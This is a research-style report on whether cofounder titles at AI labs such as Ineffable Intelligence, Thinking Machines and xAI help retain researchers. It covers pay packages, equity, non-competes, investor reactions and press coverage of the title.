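Sixteen of the 21 cofounders, or 76%, left. Musk, Sutskever and Murati still run their companies, but of the other 18 cofounders, only Levy and Schulman remained. Ineffable's six resemble those 18 much more than they resemble Silver, so at first sight their prospects of staying look poor.

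The share of cofounders who left depends heavily on which companies are counted. Excluding xAI lowers it from 16 of 21 (76%) to 5 of 9 (56%). Keeping xAI and adding Anthropic, whose seven cofounders were all still there in early 2026, five years after they started the company, makes it 16 of 28 (57%). Anthropic's record alone could suggest that the title retains people extremely well. The departures also aren't all independent, because colleagues influence one another. Zoph and Metz left together, and someone at xAI who saw half the founding team leave had a new reason to follow.

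A bigger problem is that companies give the title to the researchers they most want, and rivals want the same people. Even if the title makes holders a little more likely to stay, they could leave more often than their colleagues because they get more and better offers. Gross and Tulloch both left for Meta while it was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars.

Equally sought-after people without founding titles have been leaving too. Axios reported that in July 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, left it for Anthropic. Several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense also left quickly. Tulloch, for one, moved on quickly from both kinds of job, spending about nine months at Thinking Machines as a cofounder and then about eleven at Meta, where he was not a founder. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving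 Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models.

A fair test of whether the title helps keep people would compare those with and without it who joined the same company at the same time, had similar equity and were equally attractive to rivals. The closest case is Thinking Machines. Huxiu reported that 13 of its 42 founding members had left by the end of July, and that only two of its original six cofounders remained. It is unclear whether the 42 include the six. Four of the six cofounders had therefore left, compared with nine of the other 36 founding members if the 42 include the cofounders, or 13 of 42 if they don't.

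| | If the 42 include the cofounders | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders who left | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Other founding members who left | 9 of 36 (25%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| Chance of losing at least four cofounders if the title made no difference | About 6% | About 11% |

The calculation in the last row assumes that every founding member was equally likely to leave. In that case, a result this lopsided would occur roughly once in 16 tries, or once in 9. The higher departure rate among cofounders is therefore suggestive, but chance could explain it. The calculation also assumes that people leave independently, which Zoph and Metz did not. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't account for OpenAI and Meta having far more reason to pursue a vice-president of research than a typical member of the first 42.

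Equity makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the title. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule that began at xAI's launch, someone who left in February 2026 would have earned 31/48 of their shares, or about 65%, and given up the rest. xAI's real terms may have been different, and the SpaceX deal may have changed them. But if the schedule was similar, several people left even though they had both the title and a great deal of money still to vest, so it would be unfair to blame the title alone for failing to keep them.

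Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) offers four reasons why AI founders leave sooner than earlier founders did. Many are researchers at heart and don't much want to run a business. The labs build such similar things that moving to a competitor feels less like desertion. Starting an AI company is relatively easy, so founders haven't suffered enough to feel bound to it. And because so many AI companies are rising in value, founders can easily replace the shares they would lose by leaving, especially when they can sell some of their shares to other investors before the company is sold or listed.

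The journalist gives no data for these explanations, and Anthropic's founders, who are researchers in the same market, have stayed. Still, if the third reason is right and early hardship ties founders to a company, the people who became Ineffable's cofounders after it had raised $1.1 billion should be less closely tied to it than Silver is.

Axios suggested in October 2025 that venture capitalists should write stricter terms to keep founders from leaving. According to Axios, they didn't, and founders instead got more chances to sell shares early. Whether Ineffable's investors did the same is not public. The title itself doesn't keep a cofounder at the company, because a cofounder who leaves keeps it. For example, when Ba left xAI, he wrote that he was "grateful to have helped cofound at the start", as Futurism reported.

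## What pay and equity do rivals offer?

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies offered researchers with scarce skills pay ranging from a salary of about $450,000 plus shares to packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No published case shows a researcher accepting a title in place of money on that scale. Where the terms of an offer are known, a senior title has usually come with more money.

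### The figures and how reliable they are

| Company | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch | Unnamed sources; Meta disputes it |
| Meta | $250 million for Matt Deitke | Press reports; terms not disclosed |
| Meta | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Executives at rival labs confirmed offers; Meta denies that anyone got such a bonus |
| OpenAI | Average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee in 2025 | Press analysis of data OpenAI gave investors |
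| Anthropic | Average of $43.9 million per employee in options and stock units, November 2026 | Calculated from the company's prospectus |
| Anthropic | $40 million in shares over four years for a new graduate | One investor on a podcast; unconfirmed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $450,000 salary for a cofounder | Disclosed in a US visa filing |

Meta's reported offer to Tulloch, worth up to $1.5 billion, is the largest and the least certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Meta had tried to hire him from Thinking Machines. According to Rebecca Henrys of the British radio station LBC, the $1.5 billion assumed top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Meta called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused, then joined Meta that October. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*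 describes his terms as undisclosed.

Meta's reported $100 million signing bonuses are also disputed. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic cofounder both confirmed that Meta was making such offers. Meta's spokesman replied that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay. The difference matters because a signing bonus is paid at the start, while someone who leaves early loses part of a package spread over several years.

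The Indian news site Oneindia reported that Deitke, who was 24, turned down $125 million but accepted $250 million, including $100 million for the first year, after Mark Zuckerberg met him in person. Oneindia was retelling another outlet's report, so the figures are only a rough guide.

OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee is better sourced. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reports that the company had about 4,000 employees and that their stock pay equalled about 46% of its revenue. The average covers all staff, so leading researchers probably got much more. An investor quoted by Fore put grants for research scientists at other well-established startups at $2 million to $4 million.

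OpenAI also dropped a rule that new staff had to stay six months before any of their equity vested, according to Particle's *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. In August 2025, it paid some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, worth several million dollars each in some cases, according to the Israeli business site CTech.

The Thinking Machines salary comes from paperwork that US employers file to sponsor a foreign worker's visa. Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc* lists 12 jobs from 2024 and 2025. One was a "Co-Founder/Machine Learning Scientist" at $450,000. The median for eight members of technical staff was $462,500, and the highest salary was $550,000.

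A newer page, Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. H1B Salaries* (2026), covers 37 members of technical staff and gives a median of only $194,834. The company may have hired more junior people, but it has advertised engineering jobs at $350,000 to $475,000, according to a16z's *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab*. The newer page may therefore mix actual salaries with the legal minimum for the occupation.

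The most recent large figure comes from Anthropic, which sold shares at $83 each when it listed on the stock market in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied that price by the 2.8 billion shares behind employees' options and restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the holder meets certain conditions. The total came to an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The prospectus doesn't show how the awards were distributed, and the stock units had not yet vested.

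Employees can exercise their options at an average price of $2.91, so most of the options' value comes from growth after Anthropic granted them. The $43.9 million therefore doesn't show what Anthropic offers a typical recruit. The podcast claim is closer to an actual offer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), the investor Jason Calacanis said that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in shares.

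Top pay seems to be lower outside the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports annual packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) for elite specialists in China, but 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says a handful get more than 100 million yuan. In Israel, monthly salaries have reached 90,000 shekels plus options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026).

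### When the recipient can spend it

Salary is certain for as long as the job lasts. Shares in a listed company are nearly as good once they vest, because the holder can usually sell them the same day. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large awards that vest unusually fast, so some could sell them within months.

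Anthropic's staff couldn't sell all their shares as soon as the company listed because of lock-ups, agreements not to sell before certain dates. On the first day, employees and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More batches become available from 15 December and throughout the following year. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen 21% to $88.30 by the close on 20 November, and anyone whose shares were still locked up couldn't sell them during the fall.

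OpenAI was still private in late October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to list in 2027. Its employees get cash through tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy their shares at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had held at least eight of these in five years and employees had received more than $9 billion. Unnamed sources cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) said OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more of employees' shares in August, at a valuation of $852 billion.

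An employee can't count on a tender offer, because the company decides when to hold one and how much each person may sell. Employees also don't always want to sell. In early 2026, Anthropic's employees sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected to get a better price after the listing.

Shares in a neolab are the hardest to value. There may be no buyer for years, and the shares may end up worth nothing. Kahn and Goldman write that neolabs can't afford to match large companies' cash packages for many employees. Neolabs can offer a bigger share of a smaller company, which could be worth far more if the company succeeds.

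### $250 million at Meta or 1% of a neolab

Suppose a researcher has to choose between Deitke's reported package and 1% of a neolab. The comparison below makes these assumptions:

- The researcher stays for four years in either job, and Meta's share price doesn't change.
- The neolab pays $450,000 a year, or $1.8 million over four years.
- The 1% stake costs the researcher nothing and vests in full, but later funding rounds dilute it to 0.7%.
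- The neolab either succeeds and reaches a value of $100 billion, or its shares become worthless.
- Tax and the time spent waiting for the money don't matter.

If the neolab succeeds, the stake is worth 0.7% of $100 billion, or $700 million. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected value of the neolab's offer in millions of dollars is 1.8 + 700*p*. The two offers are equal when

*p* = (250 − 1.8) / 700 = 35%

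If the neolab had a 10% chance of success, its offer would be worth about $72 million, less than a third of Meta's. The table shows how the break-even chance changes with the neolab's eventual value. It also shows the break-even chance for someone whose alternative was a tenth as large.

| Neolab's value if it succeeds | Value of the stake | Break-even chance against $250 million | Break-even chance against $25 million |
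|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $140 million | Never breaks even | 17% |
| $50 billion | $350 million | 71% | 7% |
| $100 billion | $700 million | 35% | 3% |
| $200 billion | $1.4 billion | 18% | 2% |

A neolab worth $5 billion would have to grow twentyfold to reach $100 billion. Few investors would think a company with no product has a 35% chance of that, so almost anyone with Deitke's offer should take it if money is all that matters. But someone whose other offer is $25 million could reasonably choose the neolab.

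A later payout makes the neolab look worse. If its shares paid out four years later than Meta's and the researcher could earn 8% a year in the meantime, the 35% would rise to 48%. Most people would also prefer a certain $250 million to a gamble with the same average payout. But a researcher whose neolab fails can usually get another well-paid job before the four years are up, and so would lose less money than the calculation implies.

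A title has little effect on the choice when the rival offer is huge. For a researcher who would pay $10 million to be called a cofounder, the title lowers the break-even chance only from 35% to 34% against a $250 million offer, but from 3.3% to 1.9% against a $25 million offer. The title is therefore most likely to change the decision of people with good but not extraordinary alternatives.

### DeepMind's staff as a source of recruits

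Four of the six had worked at Google DeepMind, though Czarnecki had since moved to Fundamental. Going by Zeki Data's figures, DeepMind seems to have become less able to keep such people, though the change is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

DeepMind's share of regional research hires fell by 62% over three years, from 49% to 18.6%. Zeki also found that research and engineering hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, the number of people DeepMind hired there fell by only about 29%.

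The ratio of arrivals to departures is also easy to misread. Nolan gives these figures from Zeki:

| Laboratory | Arrivals for each departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

The ratio depends on how fast a laboratory is growing as well as on how many people want to leave. Two laboratories with 1,000 staff each might both lose 100 people a year. If one hires 200 and the other hires 1,600, their ratios are 2 and 16, although their employees are equally likely to leave. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so the difference in growth could explain much of the gap between their ratios.

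DeepMind's starting point may also be unusually high. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted any Google Brain staff as arrivals, the 12-to-1 ratio partly reflects that merger.

Hiring and departure figures also depend on who is counted. Zeki counted 20,900 people at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. 宁明亮 cites another data provider, People in AI, which found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That is about one arrival per departure, compared with three in Zeki's data.

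Most people who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI rather than to neolabs. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Anthropic took a quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026, Meta took 21% and OpenAI 14%. Ineffable was therefore competing with every other employer for the remaining 40%. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left because of cash-heavy offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a laboratory before it went public. Nolan also reports that Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff.

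Some researchers had reasons to join Silver that were unrelated to pay. DeepMind has reorganised much of its work around its Gemini models and introduced a six-month delay on publishing some papers. A scientist who wanted to do open-ended reinforcement learning research might have joined Silver without any special title.

### Notice periods and non-competes

A British employee who resigns usually has to work a paid notice period. The employer may instead put them on garden leave, staying home on full pay but unable to start another job. A non-compete clause bars them from working for a competitor for a set time after the employment ends. English courts enforce one only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. California law voids nearly all non-competes, so DeepMind's rivals can hire more quickly there than in London.

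Some of DeepMind's UK staff have non-competes of up to 12 months, according to four anonymous former employees in a Business Insider report quoted by the technology site Slashdot. DeepMind continues to pay at least some of them during the non-compete. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* says the full year applies to some senior researchers and quotes a former employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

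A 12-month wait is long for a new company. A researcher who resigned on the day Rose registered Ineffable would have been free to join on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Fortune's story. With a six-month wait, the date would have been 19 May, three weeks after the company announced its seed round. By then, Bloomberg had already named Espeholt and Oh as part of Ineffable's leadership. They may have resigned from DeepMind earlier, had shorter restrictions, been released from them, or not yet started work.

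The old employer pays the researcher's salary during garden leave, but the new company loses months of work. Someone who agreed to join Ineffable in December but couldn't start until June would also have missed the chance to get cheap shares. A founding title would be an inexpensive way to recognise their early commitment, but there is no evidence that Silver used titles this way.

FutureSearch, a service that produces forecasts with AI, also mentions a reported 12-month ban on soliciting Google's staff. If such a ban applied to Silver from January 2026, he could not have approached his former colleagues until January 2027. The evidence for it is weak, because FutureSearch took the claim from a technology website and no contract is public. Google could also have chosen not to enforce any ban, since it owns shares in Ineffable and supplies its computing power.

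### Have titles replaced money?

The Thinking Machines filing is the only public record that shows a cofounder's salary alongside those of colleagues without the title. The cofounder got $12,500 (under 3%) less than the median member of technical staff, and $100,000 less than a machine learning scientist without the title. But the filing doesn't cover shares. Founders often take a modest salary because they own a large part of the company. If that was the case here, the shares made up for the lower salary.

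Tulloch's first answer to Meta looks like a better example, since he was a cofounder and turned down a very large offer. But he also owned part of a company that investors valued at $12 billion, and he may have believed in its work. Two months later he joined Meta, so any attraction the title had was not enough to keep him at Thinking Machines, even combined with his shares.

Money also seems to have mattered when Zoph, Metz and others left in January. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". This is one person's second-hand account. Thinking Machines also told its staff that it had dismissed Zoph, so pay may not explain his departure.

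Some offers combine more money with a higher title. A Chinese researcher told 智能涌现 about a friend who turned down ByteDance's offer of more than 2 million yuan a year because another AI company offered more than 3 million and a higher grade. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, says that the most sought-after engineers may get several offers at once that combine huge pay, senior posts and equity. When rival offers are similar, smaller things can matter. For example, the software company Cursor bought an unusual stringed instrument for a candidate who had trained as a violinist.

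At Anthropic, being a cofounder brings legal power as well as status. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders but no right to profit. The share is held by a company whose only initial members are the seven cofounders. Other employees, however well paid, get a separate class of share that lets them vote on only a few matters.

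Showing that a title had replaced money would require two offers to the same researcher, as Stern had for his biologists, with one offering the title and lower total pay. No such pair has been published for an AI researcher. Ineffable's six added cofounders may have given up some cash, because six packages the size of Deitke's would cost $1.5 billion, more than the company raised in its seed round. But Ineffable could have made up the difference in shares, and outsiders can't tell whether the title saved the company money without knowing how many shares each cofounder got.

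## What do investors and journalists take the title to mean?

When Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026, its main investors presented the company as David Silver's and publicly named none of the six added cofounders. The title therefore played no part in how they explained their decision to invest, though it could influence later investors. In September, journalists used the word "cofounder" inconsistently, sometimes within one article.

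### What investors wrote before September

Three of the investors described Silver as the founder. Sovereign AI (2026), the UK government's fund, wrote that he founded the company, Lightspeed listed him alone as "Founder & CEO", and NVIDIA soon afterwards described the laboratory as "founded by AlphaGo architect David Silver". Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, published on the day of the announcement, calls him chief executive. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, don't use the word "founder".

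Sequoia and Index did mention a team. Huang and Lin count Silver among the very few people with "the team to scale reinforcement learning", and Index praises his colleagues as technically world-class. Neither firm names any of them, although Bloomberg identified Czarnecki, Espeholt and Oh the same day. Investors spending this much had presumably asked who worked there, so what they published shows how they chose to present the company. One famous scientist makes a simpler story than a team of seven. It is unclear whether any of the investors has added the six to its account since September.

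### What the title could still change

The investors agreed on the price of the seed round months before the six changed their profiles, and no report mentions a later round. If the title affects investors, it will probably do so in the next round, when they judge how much the company depends on Silver.

Index called its investment "the ultimate people bet", and it was betting on one person. Carta, which keeps share records for startups, writes in *Seed stage or solo founders?* that most venture capitalists recoil from such a "single point of failure".

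The six reduce that risk mainly by working there. If Silver fell ill, Oh could keep the reinforcement learning research going whatever his title. Calling Oh a cofounder might suggest that Silver treats him as a near-equal, but an investor can check this by asking who sits on the board, who can approve spending and how much each person would lose by leaving.

Cofounders also bring the risk of a split. Carta's *Dynamic duos* reports that 25% to 35% of two-founder teams formed between 2016 and 2021 had split up within five years. A team of seven has 21 pairs of founders who could fall out, compared with one in a team of two.

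An investor might also expect seven cofounders to share power. Travis Howell, who studies solo founders, says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do entrepreneurs really need a co-founder?* (2026) that solo founders' companies tend to be much more centralised, sometimes even ten years after the founder has left. But the investor could be wrong about Ineffable, because none of the six added cofounders was on its board in June.

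### Do investors respond to the founding team?

An experiment by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) suggests that investors pay close attention to founders. They worked with AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors and used to email investors about selected companies. An email could describe a company's founders, its progress in the market and its existing investors, but AngelList included each of these only if it was impressive enough. The experimenters randomly left out some of these details, so different people received different versions of the same company's email.

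*What Really Matters to Early-Stage Investors?* (Zimmerman, 2015) describes a study in which researchers sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 investors. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founders, but not about progress or existing investors. Experts in a company's field responded to the founders as strongly as everyone else. Bernstein, one of the researchers, thinks these experts could judge the idea for themselves and cared about whether the founders could carry it out.

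The experiment measured whether investors chose to learn more, but not whether they invested. It varied what they knew about the founders' quality and didn't test the effect of giving more people the title. Oh's record would be just as good if Ineffable called him a founding scientist, but the title could still affect an investor's first impression because a short profile of a startup often describes only its founders.

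Carta's data on American startups show that companies with one founder raise venture capital less often. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025), solo founders started 35% of the companies formed in 2024. They started only 17% of those that were both formed and funded by venture capitalists that year. Dividing each group's share of the funded companies by its share of all companies gives

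(17/35) / (83/65) = 0.38

A company with one founder was thus about 38% as likely as one with several to raise venture capital before the end of the year. Carta's later reports give a lower solo share for 2024, at 31% in *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) and 30% in *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025). Using 30% and keeping the 17% would raise the result to 48%.

In 2025, solo founders started 36% of new companies and closed 20% of funding rounds. The gap looks just as wide for that year, but many companies that raised money in 2025 started years earlier, when solo founders were rarer. Walker and Shad put the solo share at 23.7% in 2019.

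These figures don't show that investors turn people down for being alone. Some solo founders never ask for venture capital, and others may be alone because nobody liked the idea enough to join them. Todd Hall, who works with Howell, says in the University of Kansas's *Entrepreneurs need partners unless solo founder has broad and deep experience* that investors may ask, "Why is this person alone?" This was hardly a problem for Silver, who raised Europe's largest seed round while investors presented him as the only founder. Howell says many venture firms have an explicit policy of funding only companies with cofounders. The new titles would satisfy such a policy, but a firm that badly wanted to invest in Ineffable would probably have made an exception.

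### Do companies with more founders do better?

The best-known evidence in favour of founding alone is *Sole Survivors* (Greenberg and Mollick, 2020), a survey of people who had raised money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. About 12% of the 65,326 people emailed completed it. The main analysis covers 3,526 ventures that had become formal organisations.

Their simplest statistical model uses only the number of founders, so its coefficients convert directly into percentages. For example, the share of solo founders' ventures that were still running as for-profit businesses is

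1 / (1 + *e*^−(−0.169 + 0.839)) = 66%

The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. The few remaining ventures had merged with another organisation or found a buyer.

| Number of founders | Running as a for-profit business | Running as a non-profit or artistic project | Closed or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

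Solo founders also reported more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams. Greenberg and Mollick estimated that a solo founder's odds of having a running for-profit business were 2.6 times those of a team of three or more, after adjusting for the founders' experience, the money they raised and their industry.

A popular summary, Greenberg and Mollick's *Venture Investors Take Note*, restates this as "about 2.5 times more likely to survive", which overstates the result. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. In the table, they are 66/34 for solo founders and 46/54 for larger teams, so solo founders' odds are about 2.3 times as high. But their chance of survival, 66%, is only 1.4 times the larger teams' 46%. Part of the difference also exists because teams more often ran non-profits and arts projects, which can survive without being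 businesses.

People choose whether to found a company alone, so Greenberg and Mollick can't tell whether the number of founders caused any of this. They also surveyed only people who had already succeeded at crowdfunding. Together, the ventures raised $151 million that way, about a seventh of what Ineffable raised in one round.

In other research, teams did better than solo founders. *The Science of Startups* (2023) found that companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one. It counted a company as successful if it had listed on the stock market, found a buyer or bought another company. Howell and Hall, in *Lone genius or lonely fool?*, also found that solo founders did worse. They used data from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the company database Crunchbase, and counted a stock market listing or a sale as success.

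The different definitions of success may explain much of the disagreement. A small business that supports its owner for ten years counts as a success in the Kickstarter survey but not in the other two studies. Investors in Ineffable need a listing or a sale to get their money back, so the definitions used in the studies that favour teams are closer to what they care about.

Howell and Hall found a smaller disadvantage for solo founders with broad or deep experience. Howell's university reports that those with both can do as well as teams, though in the paper's abstract Howell and Hall claim only that they come closer. Silver has deep experience, and Gorham's fundraising and Apps's programme management would give the company more breadth, but it would have their skills whether or not it called them cofounders. *Going Alone or Together?*, a study of 70 new ventures, found that successful solo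 founders relied on "cocreators rather than cofounders", which let them get help and keep control. Ineffable seemed to have a fairly similar arrangement in the spring.

Many of these comparisons can be skewed because companies can give people the founder title later. Howell and Hall identified founders through Crunchbase and LinkedIn. Someone who counted Ineffable's founders that way might have found one in June and seven in September, even if nobody had joined in between. If successful companies give the title to more people as they grow, they will seem to have had more founders from the start. The extra founders may have contributed nothing to that success. *Startups and Stanford University* (2017), which covers 5,181 founders, warns that "founder" has no strict definition and that some people call themselves founders of companies whose other founders would disagree.

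*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) partly avoids this problem by using the names listed when a product launched. It covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote for new software and other digital products. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of each day's top ten rose from 50% to 53%. The gain was largest for teams of five or more.

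That is mildly encouraging for a company with seven cofounders. But the people listed on Product Hunt can include designers and engineers who aren't founders, and a larger team has more friends to vote for it. A day's ranking on a software website is also weak evidence of how a research laboratory will do over several years.

### When a founding claim could mislead in law

In English law, an investor who sues over a misleading claim about a company's founding generally has to show that the claim was a false statement of fact, that it was important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision ("material"), and that they relied on it when they invested. The company may still avoid damages by proving that it had reasonable grounds to believe the claim. To prove fraud, the investor has to show that whoever made the claim knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

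Calling someone a "cofounder" would probably not count as a false statement on its own, because the word has no legal definition and people sometimes use it for those who joined after the company was registered. A claim about dates would be easier to disprove.

Suppose Oh joined Ineffable in April 2026, but the company told a new investor in 2027 that he had worked there full-time since November 2025. That would be false, and it could be material. If Oh was still at DeepMind during those months, Google might own anything he invented in the course of his job, in which case the investor would be paying for a company that didn't own those inventions.

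The investor would also need to have relied on the claim. English courts don't usually reject a case because the investor could have checked the facts and didn't. But someone who had read Oh's contract and knew when he started could hardly say the claim had misled them. The April investors can't have relied on changes the six made to their profiles later, though they could have relied on anything Ineffable told them privately before they invested.

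Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it can be a crime to make a statement you know is materially false to persuade someone to buy shares, even if nobody relies on it or buys any. American securities law also lets the regulator act without proving that anyone relied on a false statement. No report mentions a complaint from any investor or regulator about Ineffable's use of the title.

### How the press used the word

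In January, Kahn reported that Silver was leaving DeepMind "to found his own AI startup". Kahn's September story put "cofounders" in quotation marks in the headline and opening sentence, but not in the photo caption or in a later reference to "the fifth cofounder". The Next Web used the word in its headline but disputed it in the opening sentence. *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026), published the next day by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, left the word out of its headline and kept it in quotation marks in the text.

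The table shows what someone might believe after reading only these words.

| Where the words appeared | Wording | What a reader might believe |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, headline | Ineffable "adds six 'cofounders'" | Six people have just joined, and the title may be doubtful |
| Fortune, photo caption | "The seven Ineffable Intelligence cofounders" | Seven people started the company |
| The Next Web, title | "Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports" | The company announced the titles |
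| The Next Web, opening sentence | Ineffable "handed the title of cofounder to six people who did not found it" | The six have a title they didn't earn |
| CFi.CN, headline | Six star recruits from DeepMind join an AI laboratory | All six came from DeepMind |

The Next Web's title matters because people often see it in search results without opening the article. It is slightly inaccurate, since Ineffable confirmed only the hires.

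The quotation marks alone don't show whether Fortune was questioning the title or only attributing it to the six's own profiles. The Next Web's writer took them as a sign of doubt and wrote that "the punctuation is earned". But Kahn also puts quotation marks around "neolabs" in the same Fortune story, without seeming to doubt that neolabs exist.

The plainest mistake is in CFi.CN's headline, which implies that Silver recruited all six people from DeepMind, his old laboratory. The article itself says that only four came from there. The headline also doesn't mention that anyone called them cofounders.

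A journalist could have avoided most of these problems by attributing the title and saying that the start dates were unknown: "Six senior staff at Ineffable Intelligence, the AI company David Silver launched this year, now call themselves cofounders, but the company has not said when they joined." A headline could be as short as "Six at Ineffable Intelligence take cofounder title", which would be accurate whether or not they deserve the title.
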